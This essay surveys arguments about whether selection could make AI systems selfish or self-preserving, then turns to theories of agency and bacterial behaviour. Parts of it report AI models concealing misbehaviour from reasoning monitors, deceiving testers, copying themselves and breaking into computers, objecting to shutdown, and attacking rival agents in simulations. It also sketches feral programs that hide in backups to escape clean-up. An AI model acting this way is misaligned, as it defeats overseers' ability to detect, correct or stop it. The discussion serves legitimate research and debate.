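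Hendrycks's conclusion also depends on what counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, and adds that a system can be selfish without knowing what a human is. By this definition, software that puts people out of work is selfish, and markets clearly select for it, since employers buy whatever does the job most cheaply. But a translation program that replaces translators is selfish in this sense and doesn't resist being switched off. To establish that markets favour systems that do resist, Hendrycks must show that buyers either can't detect the resistance or don't mind it.

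### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more conditional version of the argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They write about "evolvable AI", systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, this could happen in two ways. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems spread in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common. The researchers argue that the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

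One of their examples is Tierra, an experiment by the biologist Tom Ray. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes it as a kind of digital soup in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations, without human oversight. Parasites evolved, followed by other parasites that exploited them. The first parasites were programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead. They were shorter, so they took less time to copy. They behaved like cheats, but they couldn't predict anything and nobody had rewarded them for cheating.

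In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown describe a similar world they built, where random mutations alter programs on a grid. They report that complexity can develop in code that can at first only copy itself.

These experiments show that selection can produce exploitation without intelligence. They are weaker evidence that it will do so among today's AI systems, because the experimenters supplied programs that could already copy themselves and an environment where only copying mattered. Tierra programs were also tiny, whereas each running copy of a large AI model needs expensive hardware, which an AI system would have to obtain before it could multiply.

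Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI research is nevertheless moving towards an ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which software agents rewrite their own code. The system tests the new versions and keeps the promising ones as parents for the next round. Boudry replies that the tests are sets of programming problems chosen by people, so people still determine which agents reproduce. Under the PNAS paper's definition, this is a breeder scenario, even though the agents propose the changes themselves.

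### Why dogs are docile

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that we should therefore expect selfish machines. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the most Darwinian cases, small, undirected changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody chooses which will last. In AI development, by contrast, engineers often make large changes at once, and companies borrow ideas from rivals, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide both what to try and what to keep.

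Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution occurs under either kind of selection, but they argue that the kind of selection is crucial to which traits evolve. They say Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of natural selection to argue that it applies to AI, but a narrower one, blind selection, to argue that it will produce selfishness.

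Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. They vary, they inherit their temperaments, and some have more puppies than others. But many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich treat human control of reproduction as the mark of domestication. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, and present AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced.

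Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. But Boudry and Friederich deny that competition by itself pushes breeders towards selfishness. They point out that competition between airlines has made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

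The airline comparison works because everyone can see a crash. If an AI system hides what it is doing, its users can't penalise its maker for it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that modern AI is opaque even to its engineers, but reply that this was normal for breeders, who knew nothing about DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Breeders did succeed despite their ignorance, but an AI system, unlike a potato, might be able to tell when someone is testing it.

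Boudry and Friederich find this possibility circular. A system would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish, so hiding can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good objection to explaining selfishness by evolution alone, but selfishness could start another way. A planner could work out that its makers would change its goals if they knew them, which would give it a reason to hide those goals, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation implies. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian, but don't claim they are impossible.

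### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have a different objection to the comparison with dogs. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers and breeders selected animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield in cows, that didn't affect people's ability to control them. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might also help a system deceive people and escape.

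Boudry answers with Pinker's point that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. If that is right, selecting for intelligence alone wouldn't make AI systems harder to control. But if they wanted to escape for any other reason, including one they had worked out for themselves, selecting for intelligence would make them much harder to control.

The PNAS paper also objects that there is no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it, and users may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers and dog owners whose separate choices produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He thinks AI systems are less likely to converge on one dangerous type when so many breeders want different things. If some users breed a harmful system, he attributes the harm to their intentions, as with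 tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. Those users may be to blame, but that doesn't stop a system bred to evade controls from evading them.

In July 2026 PNAS published a letter from Boudry that condensed these arguments. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous but called claims that it was close "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions, or had broken into other computers to do so. They thought this could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they didn't regard it as a product of evolution. With so much at stake, they argued, regulators should act before the danger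 is certain.

In *What Does AI Want?*, a response on his website, Boudry accepts that breeders will see only outward behaviour but says this was true of every breeder until recently. He is wary of appeals to precaution because avoiding a technology can also do harm. For example, he blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution caused by the fossil fuels burned in its place.

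A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread because the markings fool predators. Boudry argues that a language model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving people, and that what looks like deception is an imitation of the people whose writing it learned from. He adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI companies train against deceptive behaviour when they notice it, so deception makes a model less likely to have successors.

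Companies can do this only to deception they notice. They test many versions of a model and build on those that do well. If a version does well because it hides bad behaviour from the testers, its deception has helped determine what gets copied, which is the kind of feedback Boudry says is missing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

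### How good the testing has to be

The earlier arithmetic helps to show how much this matters. Suppose that a selfish variant would leave 5% more copies than a docile one, but that testers find and delete a share *d* of its copies in every generation. It can spread only if

1.05 × (1 − *d*) > 1.

Testing therefore doesn't have to be very good to hold back a trait with a small advantage. Catching one in twenty of the copies that have it is enough to stop the trait from spreading. If testers catch half, hardly any copies with the trait will be left after a few generations.

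Now suppose a selfish variant appears that the tests can't detect. It leaves twice as many surviving copies as the detectable kind, so even if it starts as one in a thousand of the selfish systems, it will be half of them in ten generations. Its advantage over the docile systems is only 5%, so if it starts as one in a thousand of the whole population, it will need 142 generations to reach half. Testing therefore works against most selfish systems but leaves the ones it can't detect.

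The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a more pessimistic warning from a PNAS paper that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. But an antibiotic kills nearly all the susceptible bacteria, which leaves a resistant one with hardly any competitors. Testing that removes only selfish AI systems leaves the docile ones in place, and an undetected selfish system has to outgrow them. The comparison with antibiotics fits better if AI systems are already copying themselves freely and people are trying to delete them all, because a system that is harder to delete would then be left with hardly any competitors.

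It may be hard to tell which of these situations we are in, because a system could gain control over its own copying gradually. In another PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

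### When selection would favour helping people

In 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from a purely verbal argument, even though evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Lo and Zhao have since built a formal model in which some copies of an AI system spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on reproducing. Helping people makes the human population better off, but that alone doesn't favour the helpful copies, because the selfish ones share the benefit without contributing to it.

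Helpfulness can still spread if it works as a kind of insurance. Copies of the same system share software and hardware, so one fault can disable them all, and they may need people to restore them. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that a selfish copy normally leaves 2 copies and a helpful one 1.5. One period in ten, a fault disables the whole lineage, and people restore only the helpful copies. In those periods a helpful copy leaves 1 copy and a selfish one leaves none. If a share *f* of the lineage is helpful, its long-run growth rate is

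0.9 × ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.1 × ln(*f*),

which is highest when *f* is 0.4. A lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first fault, while one with only helpful copies grows more slowly than it could. Selection therefore favours lineages in which 40% of the copies help people, although none of them need care about people at all.

This advantage disappears if selfish copies recover too easily. In the example, selection favours no helpfulness once a selfish copy leaves more than about 0.31 copies in a bad period. This is true whether people restore selfish copies by mistake or the copies have learned to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao derive limits for both cases: people must choose accurately enough which systems to restore, and the systems must still depend on people.

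Either condition could fail. AI systems that can repair themselves need people less. Telling helpful systems from selfish ones takes time and money, and since everyone benefits from the result, each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining. Harsher penalties don't necessarily help, because when tests are imperfect, a severe enough penalty can make evading the tests more worthwhile for systems than complying.

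The model gives conditions rather than probabilities, and it reduces AI behaviour to a choice between helping and reproducing. But it challenges assumptions that Hendrycks and Boudry make too quickly. Competition doesn't always favour selfish systems, though Hendrycks's argument tends to suggest that it does, and docility produced by breeding may not last once the breeders have less influence over which systems survive.

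### AI that reproduces without supervision

Boudry and his critics agree about the most dangerous case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computers and electricity over many generations, selection could make them resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", like a domestic animal that escapes and breeds on its own. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks somebody will eventually release one anyway, by accident or on purpose. The PNAS paper calls for keeping copying under complete human control.

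Copying alone would not make AI systems evolve. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses spread without evolving, because their copies don't vary. AI systems might supply the variation themselves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model could similarly predict what it needed in order to replicate, find suitable code, and add it to itself. But a system able to do that would be planning its own evolution, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent system would leave its future to blind selection. If it didn't, the traits of its descendants would depend mostly on its goals.

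The two sides disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems helping to hunt down feral ones. He notes that parasites almost never wipe out the species they live on, partly because a parasite without hosts dies too. Lo and Zhao find the same protection in their model, but only while AI systems can't restore themselves without people. A feral system that could keep its own computers running wouldn't need its hosts, so the comparison with parasites would no longer be reassuring.

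A feral system wouldn't have to be clever. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly says that evolving robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, particularly if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. Blind selection would matter most for systems too simple to plan, since they couldn't choose how their descendants would turn out.

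A small program could spread from one computer to another, with occasional changes to its code. If versions that hide in backup files survived more clean-ups, nearly all copies would hide after a few hundred generations. They would hide without having a final goal that hiding serves or any representation of a clean-up. The program would then have a survival drive in the same sense as a bacterium, even though engineers wrote its first ancestor.

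The coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives, but the program would go on hiding and copying itself whether or not this achieved anything. It might also sacrifice some copies, as a hive sacrifices bees, if that helped the rest to spread. It would take computing power that people needed, and more of it with every surviving generation, though it would have no goal of ruling them.

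## The view that only living things can care about survival

Di Paolo works in the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that traces minds back to the way living things keep themselves going. On this view, a bacterium has a stake in what happens to it because it has to keep making itself. A program that spread by hiding in backup files would behave much like a bacterium, but by Di Paolo's standard it would have no such stake and so wouldn't care about surviving, even if natural selection had shaped it for thousands of generations.

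### How a cell makes itself

The biologist Humberto Maturana and the neuroscientist Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, or self-creation, for this kind of organisation. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own parts, and those parts keep the processes running and set the system apart from its surroundings.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how this works in a cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes and the fats assemble into membranes, but only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell maintains that composition by moving substances in and out through its membrane, using proteins that its metabolism has made. If one of these processes stops for long, the others begin to fail too.

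A crystal can last much longer than a cell, but it makes nothing once it has formed. A candle flame is more like a cell because it lasts only as long as it keeps drawing in fuel and air, but it doesn't make its own wick.

A cell needs matter and energy from outside to rebuild its parts, and would starve if it sealed itself off. But to remain distinct from its surroundings, it must also keep some things out and its own molecules in. If it let everything through, it would dissolve. Quanta Magazine credits Di Paolo with noticing this tension in 2005. The cell manages it by adjusting what its membrane lets through as its needs and the conditions outside change.

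Sugar is therefore good for a bacterium that is short of energy, and a toxin is bad for it, but neither is good or bad for a crystal. But autopoiesis alone doesn't explain why one situation is better than another, because a system either is autopoietic or isn't. A starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added the idea of adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its own state and its interactions with its surroundings so that it moves away from whatever would destroy it. For example, a cell has this capacity if it responds to falling energy before the energy runs out.

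### Why a language model has nothing at stake

Jaeger concludes that all organisms, from bacteria to humans, set their own goals, and that the first of these is to stay alive. Nobody gave a bacterium this goal, and it can pursue the goal without thinking. An algorithm's goals always come from outside. This is true even of a language model, though less obvious, because its developers specify only a very general goal, such as finding patterns in a huge body of text to complete phrases.

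A cell also has to work constantly to keep existing, whereas people can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it as often as they like without affecting how well it runs. Gefter's essay in Quanta Magazine adds that what a language model writes has no effect on the model itself. If the model were autonomous as a cell is, its output would maintain the network that produced it, and the wrong words could make that network fall apart.

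Jaeger doesn't think a robot body would solve this. Engineers would have to supply the robot's sensors and motors, while a cell makes its own equivalents. He accepts that computers can simulate self-producing systems, but the simulation doesn't build or repair the computer. A true artificial agent would have to make its own hardware to suit its own goals, and Jaeger thinks it is more likely to come from a biology laboratory than from current AI research.

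Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, similarly call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They deny that it has autonomous agency but accept that it can carry out tasks structured by a purpose.

Hinton, by contrast, expects AI systems to adopt survival as a subgoal of whatever people ask them to do. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a system that intrinsically cared about existing wouldn't put our goals first and its existence second. On this view, survival has to be the core goal, and a machine can't come to care about it by working out that it needs to exist to fetch coffee.

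This is a good account of how a bacterium differs from a coffee robot, but it doesn't refute Hinton's prediction about behaviour. A chess program defends its king against every threat it can detect, although losing the king does it no harm. A planner whose model of the world included its own off switch could defend itself in the same way.

### A machine that would refuse to work

Di Paolo thinks people could conceivably build a machine that cared about existing, which he calls a "free artifact". In Quanta Magazine, he described a hypothetical robot that keeps its skills only by using them. Using them can make it overheat, so it has to rest, but if it rests too long it loses the skills it needs to look after itself. Everything the robot did would therefore matter to it. If given a task, it might ask to do it tomorrow. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous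 robot, because it would probably consider a trip to Mars too risky and tell them to go instead.

Di Paolo's robot would do less work than people wanted and avoid danger even when the task required facing it. This is almost the opposite of Omohundro's chess robot, which he predicted would play for ever and fight anyone who interrupted it. Gefter concludes that real autonomy would make AI much less useful.

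Giving AI a need to survive might not make it safer. Gefter allows that an autonomous machine might want to take over the world or only to talk about the weather. A robot that had to stay cool and charged would have a lasting reason to secure electricity, which people need too.

The prediction also doesn't fit all organisms well. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Jaeger acknowledges that some organisms sacrifice themselves, and explains most cases by the benefit to their offspring or relatives. But that explanation relies on natural selection, since a salmon doesn't need to spawn to maintain its own body. So Di Paolo may be right about a robot that maintains itself but has never evolved, even though staying alive is not the core goal of every organism.

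### Real and apparent goals

Boudry also thinks that AI systems lack real goals, but his argument starts from evolution. He says people use the word "goal" both for an evolved creature's drives, which persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self, and for a digital system's narrow targets, which depend on the context and involve no desire for self-preservation. He thinks a chatbot that professes undying love only appears to have romantic feelings.

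The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defended talk of AI drives against a similar criticism. It points out that people at AI companies also talk about their models' motivations, and says they do so because it is "useful and predictive". Boudry replies that this assumes there is no other way to make sense of the models' behaviour. Part of the disagreement can be tested. If a system's goals depend on context, predictions of its behaviour based on lasting drives should be poor.

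A further difficulty is that a bacterium's goals may also be only apparent. *Living systems* examines whether scientists should describe living things in terms of purpose and value when they avoid such language for the rest of nature, and finds that the enactive approach and Maturana's autopoietic approach give different answers. If a cell's goals are only a way of describing its chemistry, then neither bacteria nor language models really want anything, though they still differ in how they persist.

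*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a reason to expect a language model's apparent goals to be unstable. A model learns to continue text, including science fiction about AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so it will play the part of such an AI if given a suitable prompt.

They compare this to the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model doesn't choose an object at the start and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the questioner asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object. A model's wish to survive might be just as easy to replace.

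Shanahan and colleagues think that once a model can use tools such as email, the difference between acting on its own behalf and playing a character who does so begins to look unimportant in practice. A model only playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person whose life was in danger.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts much the same point. She told Quanta Magazine that people imagine chatbots have a survival instinct because chatbots use language so well. But she also warned that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have "catastrophic effects" even if the systems were just role-playing.

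In 2023, Jaeger expected that algorithms would still need people to mediate their effects on the world, and saw the real danger as people using them to deceive. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got into another company's computers without having made their own hardware. An AI system may never be an agent in Jaeger's sense, but this doesn't limit the harm it can do.

### Building organism-like machines

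Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees that today's machines lack the agency of living things but worries that engineers will give it to them, perhaps by accident. On this account, an organism captures energy from its surroundings and uses it to maintain and reproduce itself. A bacterium can do this, while a virus outside a cell is inert. Hossaini calls machines with this ability "biodigital agents".

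Such machines wouldn't have to be intelligent. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Its limited vision and movement made the problem simpler. Hossaini thinks a machine like that could do widespread harm, as invasive zebra mussels do, if it could also produce its own replacements. Hossaini proposes looking for emerging agents by auditing the energy that digital systems use, since software that had started to act like an organism might use energy in an unusual pattern.

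Jaeger considers such machines a remote prospect because they would need far more adaptable materials than we have now. Hossaini thinks they could already exist on the internet without anyone knowing. The two may be thinking of different things, since software could spread through computers that people built, without having to make any hardware itself.

That possibility also suggests that Hossaini's definition leaves out some of the danger. Smallpox, one of the invasive species Hossaini mentions, is a virus. It captured no energy for itself and killed hundreds of millions of people by using their cells. Software could similarly spread using electricity that people had paid for. An energy audit might detect the software, but the software wouldn't need a metabolism to do harm.

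### What evidence could decide

Experiments may be unable to show whether a bacterium's goals are more real than a language model's, because people could agree about everything the two do and still disagree about whether either cares. But these views lead to different predictions about behaviour. Suppose a robot can put out a fire only by holding a valve open until the heat destroys the robot. A planner whose final goal is to put out the fire will stay, while Di Paolo's robot will leave. A language model playing a part may stay if the prompt describes a hero and leave if it describes a frightened machine.

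Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, ran a similar test in a simulation where language models controlled agents on a grid. Each step used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The prompts described the world and the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive. GPT-4o always complied when told to fetch treasure by a safe route, but it complied in only a third of the trials when the route crossed lethal poison.

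Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models tendencies that favour survival. Death in the simulation did not affect the model itself, so a system can act to protect itself without a body to maintain.

The poison test doesn't show why GPT-4o held back. Agents that complied got only about half as far as they did on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. A planner that wanted only the treasure would also have had no reason to go in, since a dead agent can't fetch it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went in every time, so whatever made GPT-4o hold back isn't common to all language models.

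Another test by Masumori and Ikegami fits the role-play explanation better. They placed two agents side by side with little energy and nothing to eat. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The percentages suggest a drop from five attacks in six trials to one in six. The agents were just as short of energy in the game version, so a fixed survival drive wouldn't easily explain the change.

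Researchers can also look for the source of a model's self-protective behaviour in its training text, using influence functions to estimate how much each passage contributed to a particular output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this method to an early AI assistant that had objected to being shut down. The objection seemed to come from a passage about a human's survival instinct, not one about an AI system, which is evidence of imitation in that one case. Role-play could in principle also involve planning on a character's behalf, though the paper described this as implausible for the models of the time.

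Di Paolo would find it hardest to explain a system that had no body to maintain but protected itself however researchers worded the prompt, even when doing so made it fail at its task. If AI systems protect themselves only when their task depends on it, Hinton's prediction about their behaviour will be correct, but Di Paolo could still say that nothing matters to these systems.

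## What bacteria do, and how it differs from planning

Survival and reproduction explain nearly everything about why bacteria behave as they do, since natural selection has kept whatever left more copies. But they are a poor description of the behaviour itself, some of which looks like seeking power. Bacteria track down food, poison their rivals and act together in large numbers, and some of them changed the composition of the atmosphere. They do all this without predicting the results.

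### How *E. coli* finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims with several flagella, stiff corkscrew-shaped filaments turned by motors. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When the motors turn clockwise, the flagella separate and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second on average and covers about 35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second.

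The cell can change how soon it tumbles, but not which direction it faces afterwards. It waits longer to tumble if food is becoming more plentiful. Suppose it swims at 30 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.1 seconds towards the food and 0.9 seconds away from it. One run each way takes it 33 micrometres forward and 27 back. Including the two tumbles, it gains 6 micrometres every 2.2 seconds, even though half its runs go the wrong way.

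*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the chemistry behind this. When receptors on the cell's surface bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, an enzyme called CheA becomes less active. CheA attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then makes the cell tumble. With more aspartate, less CheY carries phosphate, so the cell runs longer before tumbling.

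By itself, this would let the cell respond only to the current amount of aspartate, but to climb towards food it has to detect a change. Two more enzymes make this possible. One adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and the other removes them. When aspartate binds, the receptors slowly gain tags, which cancel its effect. If the concentration then stays constant, the cell soon goes back to tumbling at its usual rate, however much aspartate there is. The tags take several seconds to catch up, so the cell's tumbling depends on the difference between the current concentration, reflected in the binding, and the recent concentration, reflected in the tags.

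In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues put the enzyme's response time at about 0.05 seconds and found that resetting takes about 10 seconds. Experiments in the 1980s showed that cells compare the past second with the three seconds before it. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reported that mutants without the two tagging enzymes still responded to the past second but did not compare it with the earlier seconds. After a small change in concentration, these mutants did not return to normal within periods of up to 12 seconds.

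A longer memory would let the cell average out more of the randomness in how molecules arrive. But collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, so older readings would be little help in judging its current direction.

The cell has very little information about whether it is swimming towards higher concentrations. To know, it would need about one bit per run, which is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Mattingly and colleagues found that in a shallow gradient it gets only about a hundredth of a bit per second. With runs of about a second, this is like guessing right 56% of the time. Yet the cells climbed at about two-thirds of the highest speed possible with so little information. In the steepest gradient tested, they advanced about a millimetre every ten minutes.

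Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues later found, in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), that the molecules reaching a cell in a shallow gradient carry about a hundred times more information than its signalling system captures. Most of the loss comes from noise inside the cell, but *E. coli* makes good use of the information it does capture.

Tumbling at random looks wasteful compared with steering, but steering requires knowing which way to turn. Betancourt, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete turn strategies emerge in information-limited navigation*, compared the two in a two-dimensional model. Let *i* be the rate at which the cell gets information and *D* the rate at which random collisions turn it. When information is scarce, the speed of climbing, as a fraction of swimming speed, is about

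√(*i*/2*D*) for steering if the cell can tell left from right,

√(*i*/4*D*) for tumbling, and

√(*i*/8*D*) for steering if it can't tell left from right.

A swimming *E. coli* can't tell left from right, so tumbling takes it up a chemical gradient about 41% faster than steering would. (*Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* describes some surface-crawling bacteria that can sense a gradient across their bodies.) In the model, reversing direction would work better than tumbling when information is scarce, but worse when it is plentiful. *E. coli* has evolved a good method for its circumstances, though not necessarily the best one for every gradient.

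This system doesn't represent food as food. In a 2021 study, Mattingly and colleagues made gradients of a chemical that resembles aspartate but that *E. coli* can't digest, and the cells still swam up them. The tags on the receptors don't record where the cell has been or how far away the food is, and they don't represent what will happen if it finds none. Suppose a cell has reached a small patch of sugar, and a much richer patch lies a few millimetres away with almost no sugar in between. Whenever the cell swims outwards, the concentration falls and it tumbles sooner. It therefore tends to stay where it is, whereas a planner that knew about the richer patch would cross the gap.

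Antikythera's *Survival* gives the bacterium more credit, arguing that evolution has built into the cell a model of its surroundings, its own hunger and the effects of its actions. It compares the cell's running estimate of how often it meets food molecules to a baseball player's batting average, which summarises past attempts but also helps predict the next one. This is partly right, because the cell's response works only if rising sugar usually means more sugar ahead. But the cell doesn't predict the results of running and tumbling and then choose between them. It responds well because bacteria that responded worse left fewer descendants.

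### Poison, signals and oxygen

Bacteria also get food by killing competitors. Some strains of *E. coli* carry a gene for a colicin, a protein that kills closely related strains, and another gene that makes the carriers immune to it. In 1981 the biologists Lin Chao and Bruce Levin published an experiment on when this is an advantage. They mixed colicin producers with sensitive bacteria in various proportions, and grew the mixtures either in liquid or in soft agar, a jelly that keeps each colony in place. In liquid, the producers became more common only if they started as more than about 2% of the population. In agar, they became more common even when they started as one cell in a million.

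Chao and Levin attributed the difference to who got the food. In agar, the toxin kills sensitive bacteria close to the colony that made it, and the colony can use the nutrients those bacteria would have eaten. In liquid, everything mixes, so when producers are rare, most of the spare food goes to sensitive bacteria that survived.

The toxin-producing bacteria in agar gained resources by eliminating their rivals, which is roughly what people fear from a power-seeking machine. But producers also release the toxin in liquid, where it does them no good if they are rare. A planner that understood the situation would withhold the toxin until there were enough producers for it to help, or move to agar.

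Other bacteria do delay some behaviours until many cells are present, though they don't understand what they are doing. *Aliivibrio fischeri* lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid, where it gets sugar. Its glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. A cell drifting alone in the sea stays dark. Each cell constantly releases a signalling molecule, which washes away in open water but builds up when many cells are crowded together in the squid. Above a certain concentration, the molecule switches on the genes for producing light.

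Biologists call this quorum sensing. *Optimal Census by Quorum Sensing* models a cell that senses population density through the signal's concentration, averaged over time. No cell counts its neighbours or represents the squid. Scattered cells in a flask also light up if someone adds enough of the signal molecule.

Cyanobacteria, which split water during photosynthesis and release oxygen as waste, had a much larger effect on their surroundings. Around 2.4 billion years ago, this oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere. It poisoned many of the microbes then alive and eventually made animals possible. It would be odd to call this power-seeking, or even power, because no cyanobacterium could have brought about a different atmosphere by behaving differently.

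### Cells that die for their relatives

Many colicin producers can release the toxin only by bursting, which kills them. At any time only a small share of the cells in a colony do this, and the rest survive because they carry the immunity gene.

Suppose a colony has 1,000 cells and 30 of them burst, releasing a toxin. The toxin kills enough nearby rivals that the remaining 970 cells have more food and each leaves 5% more descendants. The colony then leaves as many descendants as about 1,019 cells (970 × 1.05) would have left without the toxin. The 30 cells that burst leave no descendants, but the genes that made them burst become more common because their surviving relatives also carry them. If the extra food let each survivor leave only 2% more descendants, the colony would do only as well as about 989 cells, which is worse than if none had burst.

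Damage to a cell's DNA often triggers the toxin, so some of the cells that burst might have died soon anyway. Those cells lose less by bursting, but selection would still favour bursting in a healthy cell if its relatives gained enough. A bacterium's survival drive is therefore a set of responses that tended to keep its lineage going, even though some of them, such as bursting, kill the cell.

A planner might also destroy itself, but it would do so because it predicted that this would serve its final goal. The bursting cell makes no prediction about its relatives and would burst just as readily if none were nearby.

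### Measuring how much an agent could do

The cyanobacteria show that a large effect isn't the same as a wide range of possible effects. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), proposed a measure of the range, which they call empowerment. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings:

*E* = max *I*(*A*ⁿ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ).

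Here *A*ⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, *S*ₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors read at the end, and *I* is the number of bits of information that the reading contains about the actions. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions at random. It measures how much information the agent could send to its later self through its actions.

In the simplest example, an agent on an endless grid can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring squares, and it can sense its exact position. After one step it could be in any of five places that it can tell apart, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. After two steps it could be in any of 13 squares (3.7 bits), and after five steps in any of 61 (5.9 bits). An agent with a hundred actions would have no empowerment if they all produced the same sensor reading. A dead agent also has none, because nothing it could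 do makes any difference.

An agent has less empowerment when its actions are unreliable. If it can go left or right, it has one bit of empowerment if it always goes the way it chooses, but only about 0.53 bits if it goes the wrong way one time in ten. Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid, the agent's empowerment over five steps rose to as much as 7.8 bits near the box, but only if it could sense where the box was.

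Empowerment doesn't refer to goals, whereas the definition of power used by Turner and colleagues averages over many of them. This makes empowerment convenient for comparing bacteria with machines, because nobody has to decide what goals a bacterium has.

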